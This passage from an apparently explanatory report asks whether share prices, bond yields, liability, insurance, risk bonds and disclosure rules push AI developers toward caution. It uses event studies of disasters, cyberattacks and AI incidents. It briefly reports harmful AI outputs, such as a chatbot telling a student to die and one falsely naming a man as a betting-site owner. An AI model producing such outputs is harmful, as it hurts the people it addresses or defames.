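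To check whether the fall was luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation on 5,000 sets of random dates. Using 15 trading days on either side of a release, a fall this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%, which is not significant by the usual standard. A second test, which assumes less about when labs choose to release models, gave weaker results for both windows.

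They also divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI closer around 17 releases and pushed it back around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17. This pattern is harder to explain as chance, although one might also expect yields to rise around the 13 disappointing releases, and they did not. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares showed no clear pattern.

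In a simple economic model, the average release would have had to lower expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lower the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or a world so rich that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases these add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points, which Andrews and Farboodi consider surprisingly large. It would be strange if a series of better and better models had convinced investors that AI was much less likely to change the world.

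A smaller chance of extinction cannot be the whole explanation, because the price of ordinary government bonds relative to inflation-linked ones changed at longer maturities. Extinction would make both kinds of bond worthless, so a change in that risk alone would not affect their relative price.

The result may depend on which models are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed models but rose by about 0.1 points around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Open and closed models use similar technology, so their releases probably do not give investors opposite news about human survival. Investors may have been reacting to who would profit from AI, or the release dates may have coincided with other news.

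Economists have since found several explanations for why good news about AI might lower yields. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper in which Caleb Maresca models AI that can do most human work. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the gains go to people who own risky assets, while people who buy safe bonds may expect to become poorer and so save more. A year earlier, Maresca (2025) had found the opposite with another plausible model, in which households race to build up wealth before AI arrives and expecting AI raises interest rates.

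Yields may also have fallen for other reasons. If AI makes the rich richer and they save most of the gain, the extra savings push interest rates down. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* questions whether falling yields mean that investors expect less growth. Its contributors have proposed that faster growth would improve the government's finances, making its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this in the price of insurance against an American default, which barely changed around the releases.

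Another blog post, Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objects to the original theory, arguing that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues had already conceded the related point that if AI keeps inventing new things to buy, people will still want more money however rich they become, and may go on saving.

It is therefore too early to treat bond yields as a forecast of AI, let alone a warning about it. Yields on the bonds of large, creditworthy companies also fell around the releases that made powerful AI seem closer, so if lenders were reacting to AI at all, they were charging slightly less interest.

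### Stricter liability

Some people accept that markets currently miss the worst harms but think the law could fix this. The most direct way is to make developers pay for more of the harm they cause, which raises s.

Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Both are hard to prove when even the developer can't explain why a model behaved as it did. Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness. The European Union considered but abandoned a directive that would have presumed a causal link in some cases. The EU's revised product liability rules still require a defect, and a developer could argue that unpredictable behaviour is not a defect if nobody knows how to remove it.

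Courts sometimes hold developers responsible. A Brazilian court ordered Google to pay about $4,000 after its Gemini model wrongly named a man as the owner of a betting site. Investors have no reason to notice awards of that size. Under stricter liability, share prices would reflect expected damages more fully, and investors would have more reason to ask about safety before an accident.

But liability cannot cost a company more than the company is worth. In the previous section's example of a $1 trillion accident, a company that would pay for 60% of the harm preferred to wait, assuming it could pay $600 billion. If the company is worth only $300 billion, its expected saving from waiting is at most $3 billion, so it would prefer to release even if the law made it liable for all the harm.

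Lawmakers could raise the cap on shareholders' losses. Until the 1930s, shareholders in American national banks could lose their investment and then owe the same amount again. In the example, this "double liability" would increase the saving from delay to $6 billion, enough to change the decision. It would also make AI shares much harder to sell and would still leave out nearly all of a $100 trillion loss.

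Some legal scholars would instead have courts award punitive damages for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose the delay would also cut the chance of a minor accident from 20% to 10%, and that the accident would expose a weakness that could cause a catastrophe. If a court would then impose $50 billion in punitive damages, the delay saves shareholders an expected $5 billion (10% of $50 billion), just enough to cover its cost. The company can afford the damages, so the cap no longer matters. But a judge or jury would have to put a price on a disaster that did not happen, and some disasters may come without a smaller accident first.

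### Compulsory insurance

Governments could also require developers to insure against large accidents, as many countries require of drivers. Insurers charge premiums before anything goes wrong, so a developer would pay for a dangerous model's risk immediately. If a developer had to buy $1 trillion of cover, the premium would be at least $20 billion for a 2% chance of a full claim and at least $10 billion for a 1% chance. If waiting cut the chance from 2% to 1%, it would save $10 billion in premiums and cost $5 billion in lost profit, and shareholders would see the difference in the next accounts.

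Using insurance to bring in these harms only works if somebody will sell it. Insurers are good at covering many separate risks, such as house fires, because they know roughly how many will happen each year. They have no comparable record for AI catastrophes, and a fault in one widely used model could hit thousands of customers on the same day. Insurers also have limited liability, so one that expects to go bankrupt in a catastrophe anyway may charge far too little for the risk.

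AI companies already struggle to buy enough insurance against large-scale harm, and insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability insurance. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion that would apply to almost any use of AI.

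A strict insurance requirement could amount to a ban if nobody would sell the cover. Governments could act as insurers of last resort, as some do for nuclear reactors. But taxpayers would then carry the largest risks, and developers would have less reason to reduce them unless the government charged a realistic premium. No policy can pay out after human extinction, but a premium charged in advance could still discourage a developer from taking the risk, if a government was willing to guess how large it is.

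### AI risk bonds

AI risk bonds are a proposed alternative that relies on investors instead of insurers. They are modeled on catastrophe bonds, which insurance companies have sold since the 1990s to spread the cost of hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer would sell a bond and put the money in a separate account. If an event described in the contract happened, the money would go to the victims. Otherwise, investors would get their money back with interest.

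The developer can't spend the money while it is in the account, so the extra interest works like an insurance premium. The main advantage over insurance is that the money is already there, so victims don't depend on an insurer or developer staying solvent.

The interest rate would reflect how dangerous investors think an AI model is. Suppose safe bonds pay 4% a year and investors lose everything if the event occurs. If they think the event has a 1% chance of happening in a year, they need about 5.1% interest to match the expected return on safe bonds, or about 6.1% if they think the chance is 2%. Investors who dislike risk would ask for more. In the proposal's economic model, better safety lowers the interest rate, and so does better disclosure, because investors worry less about terrible outcomes when they know more.

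However, the sums are small compared with the profits from an early release. On a $10 billion bond, cutting the risk from 2% to 1% saves the developer about $107 million a year. It would have to issue nearly $470 billion of bonds to save $5 billion a year.

Another weakness is that the developer would choose the event that triggers a payout. The proposers expect investors to demand higher interest when a trigger is too narrow or too lenient. Investors might do so for vague triggers, but a narrow trigger should lower the rate, because bondholders lose money only when the event happens and need less interest if it is rarer. A developer could get a low rate by insuring against something that will almost never happen, then advertise that rate as proof of safety. A regulator would probably have to set the triggers, or at least a minimum standard for them.

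Investors would also depend on auditors to judge the models. If developers paid the auditors, the auditors might be too generous, a complaint critics have long made about credit rating agencies. Assigning auditors at random from an approved list would reduce this problem. The bonds still wouldn't help with catastrophes, since no plausible bond issue would hold $100 trillion. The proposal is meant for the misbehaviour of current AI systems and deliberately excludes extinction.

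### Disclosure to investors

Liability, insurance and bonds all depend on someone outside the company knowing about the danger. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, require companies to publish more about AI.

One study analysed more than 7,800 notices about AI that companies had filed on Form 8-K, which they use to report important events between regular reports. About two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. Annual reports mention AI risks more often, but usually in standard phrases. According to the study, a share price cannot reveal what companies leave out, because it reflects only what investors already know.

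Strauss and colleagues model their proposal on a 2023 rule on cyberattacks. A company must report an attack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. It must also describe each year how it manages such risks. They want the same for AI incidents, along with guidance on which risks count and penalties for misleading claims. They would also reverse parts of a 2012 law that made it easier for large companies to stay private. The reversal would still matter for OpenAI, though Anthropic is now listed and already falls under the ordinary reporting rules.

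Share prices would then respond to incidents that currently stay secret, and a developer that hid its accidents would risk a fine. Strauss and colleagues report that companies now disclose cyberattacks sooner and in more comparable terms, and seem to spend more on cybersecurity.

But a rule built around what matters to investors leaves out harm that investors don't pay for. The suggested examples of a material AI incident include large outages, repeated model failures and mistakes that force a company to compensate many customers. If thieves used a model to break into a hospital and the developer owed nothing, it might not have to report anything. Strauss and colleagues also prefer to focus on actual effects on a business rather than what a model can do. A laboratory that discovered in testing that its model could help build a biological weapon might therefore have nothing to report until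 somebody used the model that way.

Disclosure would have more effect if developers were also liable for the harm they cause, because more of that harm would then matter to investors. Disclosure would still have little effect on the risk of extinction. Anthropic's prospectus already names extinction as a risk, but this gives shareholders no reason to move their money elsewhere, because extinction would make every other investment worthless too.

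### Where the three views disagree

The three views differ on four points.

1. **Whether harm reaches share prices.** People who expect restraint think lawsuits, fines and lost customers bring enough of the harm into the price to matter. People who hold the third view think this stops at the value of the company. Someone who expects markets to reward speed can accept either answer, as long as waiting costs more.
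2. **Whether prices favour release over delay.** On the speed view, investors punish a company for falling behind more than for taking risks. But prices could also favour release when investors are in no hurry at all, simply because the largest costs of an accident fall on other people.
3. **Whether companies respond.** Restraint requires managers to change their plans because of a price, or because they fear one. So does the speed view, since a founder who can ignore a falling share price can also ignore investors who want faster releases. If prices leave out the worst harms, a company that follows them closely may be no safer.
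4. **Whether governments respond.** Falling markets and rising bond yields might stop a government from taking a reckless decision, or might discourage it from slowing an industry that voters' savings depend on. This matters most for people who want to correct prices through the law, because stricter liability, compulsory insurance and disclosure rules all need a government willing to impose them.

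## Whether share prices fall when a technology harms people

Markets can restrain dangerous technology only if shareholders lose money when it hurts people. AI has a short accident record, but economists have studied decades of disasters involving chemical plants, airlines and nuclear reactors. Share prices usually fall afterwards. The average fall is often around 1%, and most of it can come from legal costs when the victims are neither customers nor business partners.

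### Explosions, plane crashes and a reactor

Capelle-Blancard and Laguna (2010), in *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?*, studied 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005. They started with about 200 explosions but dropped two-thirds because no listed company was responsible. The 38 companies involved in the rest lost on average 0.76% of their market value on the day of the explosion and 1.3%, or about $306 million, over two days. Three-quarters of the explosions came with a negative abnormal return, but only ten of the falls were clearly larger than the share's ordinary movements. In those ten cases, the loss was 3.5% after two days and 5.3% after twenty.

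Worse accidents cost shareholders more. Each death or serious injury added about $164 million to the loss. A toxic release added about $1 billion, though the true figure could be anywhere from $190 million to $1.82 billion. A toxic release was also associated with a further loss of 12% over six months, so investors may have underestimated the damage at first.

The $164 million is far more than courts normally award for a death, so compensation can't explain all of it. An explosion that kills more people usually also does more damage to the plant, closes it for longer and leads to more inspections. It may also suggest that the company's other plants are dangerous. Insurance covers much of the physical damage, so Capelle-Blancard and Laguna expected share prices to reflect mainly what companies can't easily insure, such as environmental penalties and injury claims.

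Earlier researchers found larger losses after the most famous disasters. Exxon's shareholders lost about 12% in the first month after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, and Union Carbide's shareholders lost about 30% after the Bhopal gas leak of 1984, which killed thousands of people in India. A study of 14 accidents at oil and power companies found no significant loss, but a fall of 1% would be easy to miss in a sample that small.

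Airline crashes give similar results. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, studied fatal crashes of US airlines between 1960 and 1985. The airline's shares lost about 1% of their value on average, far less than the crash cost society. They found little sign that crashes led passengers to switch airlines before the government deregulated air travel in 1978, and their estimates for later years were inconclusive.

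Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, separated airline crashes by cause. An airline's shares fell when it was at fault, for example through pilot error, but showed no clear reaction when it wasn't. This suggests that investors cared about what a crash revealed about the airline as well as what it cost.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows that shareholders can lose heavily even when few people are hurt. The reactor partly melted down but released little radiation, and researchers have found no clear effect on local people's health. But the owner, General Public Utilities, lost the reactor, had to buy replacement electricity and faced a clean-up that took 14 years and cost about $1 billion. Its shares lost more than half their value over the following year.

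After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, other utilities' share prices fell too. Hill and Schneeweis (1983), in *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Electric Utility Stock Prices*, compared utilities that used nuclear power with utilities that did not, and found that the nuclear group's share prices fell further. A likely reason is that investors expected stricter rules for every reactor. An accident at one AI developer could lower the others' share prices in the same way, which would give their shareholders a reason to care about a rival's safety.

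### Legal costs and lost trust

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, asked how much of a company's loss comes from courts and regulators, and how much from people no longer wanting to do business with it. They collected 478 violations by listed companies between 1980 and 2000 and measured how far share prices fell when the news came out, typically by 1 or 2%. They then compared the loss with the fines, damages and clean-up costs:

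**reputational loss = fall in market value − legal and clean-up costs**

The fall in market value was about the same size as the fines and clean-up costs, so there was little or no reputational loss. Suppose a steel company poisons a river, its market value falls by $100 million, and its fines and clean-up cost $95 million. Only the remaining $5 million could reflect lost business. The people who live by the river suffer, but the carmakers who buy the steel have no reason to switch suppliers.

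The result is very different for financial fraud. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Shareholders of Cooking the Books*, did a similar calculation for 585 companies that American regulators had pursued for misreporting their accounts, and found that the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. Here the victims were investors, and a company that has lied to investors must pay more to raise money from them again.

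Companies therefore seem to lose much more than their legal costs when they hurt people they need, such as customers, lenders or suppliers, but only roughly their legal costs when they hurt strangers. Airlines don't fit this pattern neatly, because passengers are customers and still didn't clearly stay away after crashes. They may have seen a crash as bad luck, or thought the other airlines were no safer.

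An AI developer whose model gives a bank wrong answers could therefore lose the bank's business without any lawsuit. If criminals use the same model to defraud pensioners, the developer's customers may not care, so its shareholders would pay for much less of the harm unless courts or regulators made them.

### What Boeing's losses prevented

Boeing's 737 MAX crashed twice in less than five months, so it is a good test of whether a large fall in share price can prevent harm. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, flight-control software relying on a faulty reading from a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down.

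Boeing's shares fell almost 7% on the day of the first 737 MAX crash. In December 2018 the company raised its dividend by 20% and authorized up to $20 billion in share buybacks. But by 1 March 2019 its shares had reached a record, more than 20% above their price before the crash, so the share price gave managers no reason to ground the aircraft.

Markets can restrain a risky decision only if the risk becomes known, and investors didn't know how dangerous Boeing's 737 MAX was. In December 2018 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the estimate became public only a year later.

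After the second 737 MAX crash, Boeing lost about 11% of its market value, or roughly $27 billion, in two trading days. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft. Boeing fired its chief executive in December 2019, and by January 2020 it put the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion. Investors clearly influenced Boeing as well as monitoring it, but this came after 346 people had died, and it was governments that ordered the grounding.

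Commercial pressure may even have contributed to the crashes. A 2020 report by the US House transportation committee described how Boeing hurried to compete with a new Airbus model. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training to move to the MAX. The promise gave Boeing a strong reason to avoid presenting the new software as a major change.

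In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the FAA about the 737 MAX. Of this, $1.77 billion went to airlines that had bought the aircraft and $500 million to the families of people killed in its two crashes, who could also sue separately. The airlines had contracts with Boeing and could buy from Airbus next time, so the split fits the pattern that companies pay more when they hurt their business partners.

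The losses didn't fix Boeing's safety problems either. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and investigators found that the bolts meant to hold it were missing. Other manufacturers may have become more careful after seeing what the crashes cost Boeing, but event studies can't detect any accidents this prevented.

### Do cyberattacks cost shareholders anything?

Cyberattacks are closer to AI incidents, because they involve software, happen often and can harm customers without destroying equipment. Two groups of researchers studied American or North American companies from 2012 to 2022 and seem to disagree about whether shareholders lose anything.

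*The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) examines 776 news reports of attacks. The target's shares lost 0.15% on the day and 0.30% over three days, both statistically significant. The estimated loss over 11 days was 0.39%, but the data were too noisy to distinguish this from zero.

In *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024) found a larger average loss but concluded that it wasn't statistically significant. Across 167 incidents at 73 companies, shares lost an average of 0.74% to 0.89% over three days, depending on the method. A later version, *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues), repeats the conclusion. The two groups agree that shares fell on average but disagree about how likely it is that the fall was due to chance.

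To judge whether an average loss could be due to chance, researchers calculate a t-statistic by dividing the loss by its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary by chance. If there were no real effect, values beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur about 5% of the time. Celeny and colleagues corrected the standard error for two problems. First, the usual test assumes that share prices vary as much on the day of an attack as on any other day, but news makes them vary more, so the average is less certain than it looks. Second, many of the victims were technology companies, whose shares tend to move together.

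For the 126 incidents with the most complete data, where the average loss was 0.84%, the corrections had these effects:

| Standard error | t-statistic | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −2.58 | Yes |
| Corrected for correlation | −2.10 | Yes |
| Corrected for correlation and volatility | −1.23 | No |

The volatility correction makes most of the difference, but it doesn't straightforwardly undermine the larger study. The 776 three-day returns had a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points, which gives a standard error of 0.136 points and a t-statistic of −2.22, exactly what Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali report. Their test therefore already includes the extra volatility, because it uses the spread of returns around the attacks. It doesn't account for correlation among the returns, and a standard error just 13% larger would make the result insignificant.

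The correlation correction in the smaller study increased the standard error by about 23%. But economists designed it for events that happen on the same days, and most cyberattacks don't, so it may be too strict. The larger sample probably just barely detected a real loss.

In either case the typical loss is small. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali put it at $309 million on the first day, but this is a poor estimate of what a typical victim lost. They multiplied the average return by the companies' average market value, $206 billion. A few giants dominate that average, and large companies hardly lost anything. Among attacks that got wide media coverage, large companies lost 0.06% over three days, which is indistinguishable from zero, while small ones lost 0.79%.

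Some attacks may lower share prices much more than others. Celeny and colleagues found an average loss of 1.3% after data breaches, in which thieves take private information, but no clear effect from ransomware and most other attacks. An earlier study also found significant losses only when intruders reached confidential data. These results fit the idea that share prices fall most when customers are harmed, although the data in many breaches may belong to people who cannot easily stop dealing with the company.

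Maréchal and colleagues also report an average loss of 5.2% for healthcare companies, but that figure is much less secure. It wasn't statistically significant in the main test, and it is based on about ten incidents, judging by the total and average losses in the earlier version.

### AI failures at ordinary companies

Researchers have begun to run the same tests on AI. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Small companies lost more than large ones, as they do after cyberattacks, and recent failures cost companies more than older ones.

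They also found that inaccurate results hurt the share price most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. This roughly fits the evidence on customers and strangers, since a chatbot that gives wrong answers fails its users, while an unfair hiring system mostly hurts rejected applicants, who were never the company's customers.

However, if the 120 failures are spread evenly across the four kinds, there are only about 30 of each. That may be enough to show a difference between the top and bottom of the ranking, but probably not that safety failures cost more than privacy failures. The ranking also concerns companies that use AI in their services, where a safety failure means something like an accident with a product. That is very different from a model helping somebody build a weapon.

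Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found that shares in five American financial companies fell by an average of 21% after AI incidents. The rest of the industry lost 0.13% over three days.

An average fall of 21% is too large to be ordinary daily noise, but five companies are too few to show the typical loss from an incident. If four of them lost 5% and the fifth lost 85%, the average would still be 21%. The companies also had higher bankruptcy risk and weaker cash flow than companies without incidents. The incidents may have caused this, or struggling companies may have been more likely to have incidents and to see their shares fall sharply on any bad news. The studies of explosions and cyberattacks found average losses near 1%, so it would be surprising if AI incidents usually caused losses 20 times as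 large.

### Whether investors charge for AI risks in advance

Two studies have looked for signs that investors mark companies down while the danger from AI is still hypothetical.

Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, treat the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as the moment when investors started to think seriously about AI's dangers as well as its benefits. They compare companies by their ESG ratings, which score how well a company handles environmental, social and governance issues. They leave out technology companies because they want to study businesses that use AI rather than build it.

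From the day before the launch to ten trading days after it, the worst-rated fifth of companies lost 2.9% relative to the return predicted from the market's movements, while the best-rated fifth gained 1.0%. The gap remained after Ceccarelli and Wang controlled for how much each company stood to gain from AI. It was larger among companies with more exposure to AI and came mainly from the social part of the ratings, especially scores for privacy and data security.

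Put options, which insure investors against a crash by letting them sell a share at a fixed price, also rose more in price for badly rated companies. Analysts didn't change their profit forecasts for these companies any more than for others. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors feared rare disasters and wanted a higher return for bearing the risk. They found a similar pattern in November 2023, when OpenAI's board suddenly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman.

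This is some of the best evidence for the restraint view, because prices moved before most of these companies had suffered any AI accident. But the main test measures every company's share price over the same two weeks of news, so anything else that favoured highly rated companies that December would have produced much the same result. The link to privacy scores makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

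Among companies with high exposure to AI, an investor who bought the worst-rated shares and bet against the best-rated ones would have earned about 55% in 2023 and 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this as a reward for bearing AI risk, but it is far too large to follow from the price fall they measured. If a share pays 4% a year and its price falls by 4% because investors want a higher return, its yield rises only to about 4.2%. Other things must therefore have helped the badly rated shares.

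Shen (2026), *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, tested whether each of several kinds of AI risk is priced. A risk is "priced" if investors earn a different average return for holding shares that are sensitive to it. Shen found 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 that mentioned both AI and risk, and used software to sort their vocabulary into 18 recurring topics. Shen removed four topics with too little about AI risk and compared the other 14 with seven categories of harm from the MIT AI Risk Repository.

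Four categories each matched topics in the newspaper well enough to produce a daily measure of news: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Shen then estimated how each share moved with unexpected changes in each measure, and whether the most sensitive shares earned different returns the following month.

Only misinformation had a reliable effect on returns. After allowing for other known influences, the shares most sensitive to misinformation earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than the least sensitive, or about 6 to 7% a year. The result held when Shen changed the estimation method and when Shen used only data from before ChatGPT's launch.

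This doesn't mean that investors punish companies for spreading falsehoods, because the misinformation measure comes from a single topic about elections, government and regulation. Its peaks mostly reflect AI policy, such as the passage of the EU AI Act and American executive orders. Shen therefore thinks it tracks how clear AI policy is. Companies that do well when the rules become clearer protect investors less against uncertainty, so investors want a higher return for owning them.

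The explanation is reasonable, but Shen arrived at it after seeing the results. The original hypothesis didn't predict whether the effect would be positive or negative. The gap in measured sensitivity between the top and bottom groups of shares shrank by about 95% in the month after Shen formed the groups, so most of the original gap was probably noise.

No topic had any weight on the category for AI system safety, failures and limitations, so Shen couldn't test it. The newspaper did cover these dangers, and Shen's sample includes an article about an AI pioneer's fear of human extinction, but such articles didn't form a distinct topic with enough of the category's vocabulary. The study therefore doesn't show whether investors demand higher returns for bearing the risk of losing control of an AI system, the risk that matters most to people who want markets to restrain AI developers.

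### Incidents at the leading AI developers

For most of 2025 and 2026, some of the developers with the most incidents were not publicly traded, so they had no share price that could fall. For *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. OpenAI had more incidents than any company that files reports with the SEC except Alphabet. Anthropic, which did not list its shares until November 2026, was also near the top.

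Alphabet is so large that most incidents would barely move its share price. Even if investors accounted for an incident fully, a $1 billion loss would lower the share price of a $2 trillion company by only 0.05%, which is impossible to distinguish from ordinary daily price changes. A single incident at Alphabet or Meta might cause a visible fall if it threatened a major product or brought heavy regulation.

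Company filings can also show which harms reach investors, because American companies must list their material risks in them. For the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after, Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether the company had named that type of risk. They used AI models to classify the text and compared samples with a human's judgement.

The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%. Alphabet's filings had already mentioned the kind of risk seen in the Gemini case, but never the kind seen in the search changes, either before or after they happened.

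Fraud falls in between. In 42% of the cases involving fraud, scams or manipulation, companies had never disclosed the risk. Criminals often advertise scams on social media with faked videos, and the victims lose the money. American law largely protects the platforms from liability for what other people post, so the platforms' shareholders lose little.

This looks much like the difference between harming customers and harming strangers. But Allmendinger and colleagues studied what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them. A company might leave out a harm because the harm costs it nothing, or because it prefers not to mention the cost. They also counted general warnings as disclosure, so even their figure of 67% is generous.

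Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study by Jiang and others which found that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have already allowed for the danger, or they may take the earlier warning as a sign that the company has the problem under control.

Governments and courts can make harm to strangers costly for shareholders. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permit, and in November the company recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition system in 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

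Information aimed at investors has sometimes made workplaces safer. Injuries at American mines fell after a law required mine owners to include safety records in their financial reports, even though the records were already public. But Allmendinger and colleagues credit regulators, courts and the press, rather than the companies' filings, with getting Cruise and Meta to change their behavior.

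## How share prices moved when AI models were released, delayed or withheld

If investors want caution, a developer's shares should hold up when it delays a dangerous model, but if they want speed, the shares should fall when it delays or when a rival overtakes it. Until 2026 researchers could study little except releases, because developers constantly released models and rarely announced slowdowns. Five public slowdowns, or calls for one, then followed in less than eight months.

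### What a typical release does to share prices

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, looked for companies whose shares rise when people use more AI. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to more than 400 language models. The data covered 380 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, between January 2024 and April 2026. They built an index of AI use from the weekly growth in tokens, spending and active users, then measured how strongly each listed company's shares moved with it. They call this measure the company's AI beta. It works like the beta in an event study, with growth in AI use in place of the market's return.

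Shares with the highest AI betas beat those with the lowest by 1.7% over five days around releases by the leading developers. The gap was 0.9% after adjusting for six known patterns in share returns, such as the tendency of recent winners to keep winning, and this smaller gap is statistically significant only by the loosest of the usual standards. Other developers' releases had a weaker effect.

A company can have a high AI beta without making AI. Retailers had some of the highest betas, while companies in health care and non-durable goods had the lowest. So the 1.7% mostly reflects investors' guesses about which ordinary businesses will gain from better models. It could come from high-beta shares rising, low-beta shares falling, or both. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the S&P 500 around releases, which suggests the gains and losses roughly cancel out across the market.

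High-beta shares also did better in ordinary weeks. Over the whole period they beat low-beta shares by 0.60% a week, or about 37% a year compounded, which is too large to be a steady reward for bearing risk. Borri and colleagues think investors may have kept revising their views about who would profit from AI. The boom in chipmakers explains part of the gap, which falls to 0.35% a week after allowing for it. OpenRouter also handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and its customers are more technical than most.

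Investors in this study responded to capability. The weekly gap was 0.52% when Borri and colleagues measured exposure by use of closed frontier models, and 0.23% when they used open-weight ones. They sorted releases by who made the model, so careless and careful releases by a leading developer count the same. Testing whether investors penalize carelessness requires looking at single releases, which gives uncertain results.

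### Alphabet and the Bard mistake

Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% on 8 February 2023, a loss of about $100 billion in market value, after Reuters pointed out an error in an advertisement for Google's new chatbot, Bard. Google had announced Bard two days earlier, under pressure from the success of ChatGPT. In the advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, although another telescope had taken one in 2004. The Nasdaq fell 1.7% on the day of the Reuters report. With an assumed beta of 1.2, Alphabet's abnormal return was about −5.7%, or nearly $80 billion. The shares fell another 4.4% the next day.

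Investors may have been reacting to the threat to Google's search business more than to an unreliable product. The mistake harmed nobody, and no court would have fined Google for it. But Google had a great deal to lose if people began searching elsewhere, since it earned more than $160 billion from search advertising in 2022. On 7 February Microsoft had presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology.

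Fear of Bing can't fully explain the fall either, because Alphabet's shares rose 4.6% on the day of Microsoft's presentation. They fell the next day, when Google held an event in Paris and gave few details about when people could use Bard. Investors probably took both the mistake and the lack of detail as evidence that Google was further behind than they had thought.

Microsoft provides a rough comparison with Google. Within a week of Microsoft presenting the new Bing, an independent researcher found that the chatbot had given wrong figures in its summary of a retailer's accounts. Google's Bard had made the same kind of error, but Microsoft's shares didn't fall noticeably. Microsoft had little search business to lose and seemed to be ahead.

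A company should test its products for longer if investors punish errors, but release the next one sooner if they punish falling behind. The fall in Alphabet's share price fits both explanations, and the comparison with Microsoft, which is a single case, favours the second.

### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

A release can also move the shares of companies that were not involved in it. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, the Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026) compared two Chinese models that nearly matched the best American ones when they were released.

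DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 at $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for its closest competing model. DeepSeek also appeared to have spent very little on training. One estimate put the cost of the base model at $5.6 million, compared with about $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, although later analysts doubted such figures. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 at $3 per million input tokens, much closer to the price of an American model. Kimi K3 also used many tokens to reach an answer, so running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

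| Share or index | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | Not yet listed | −35.1% |

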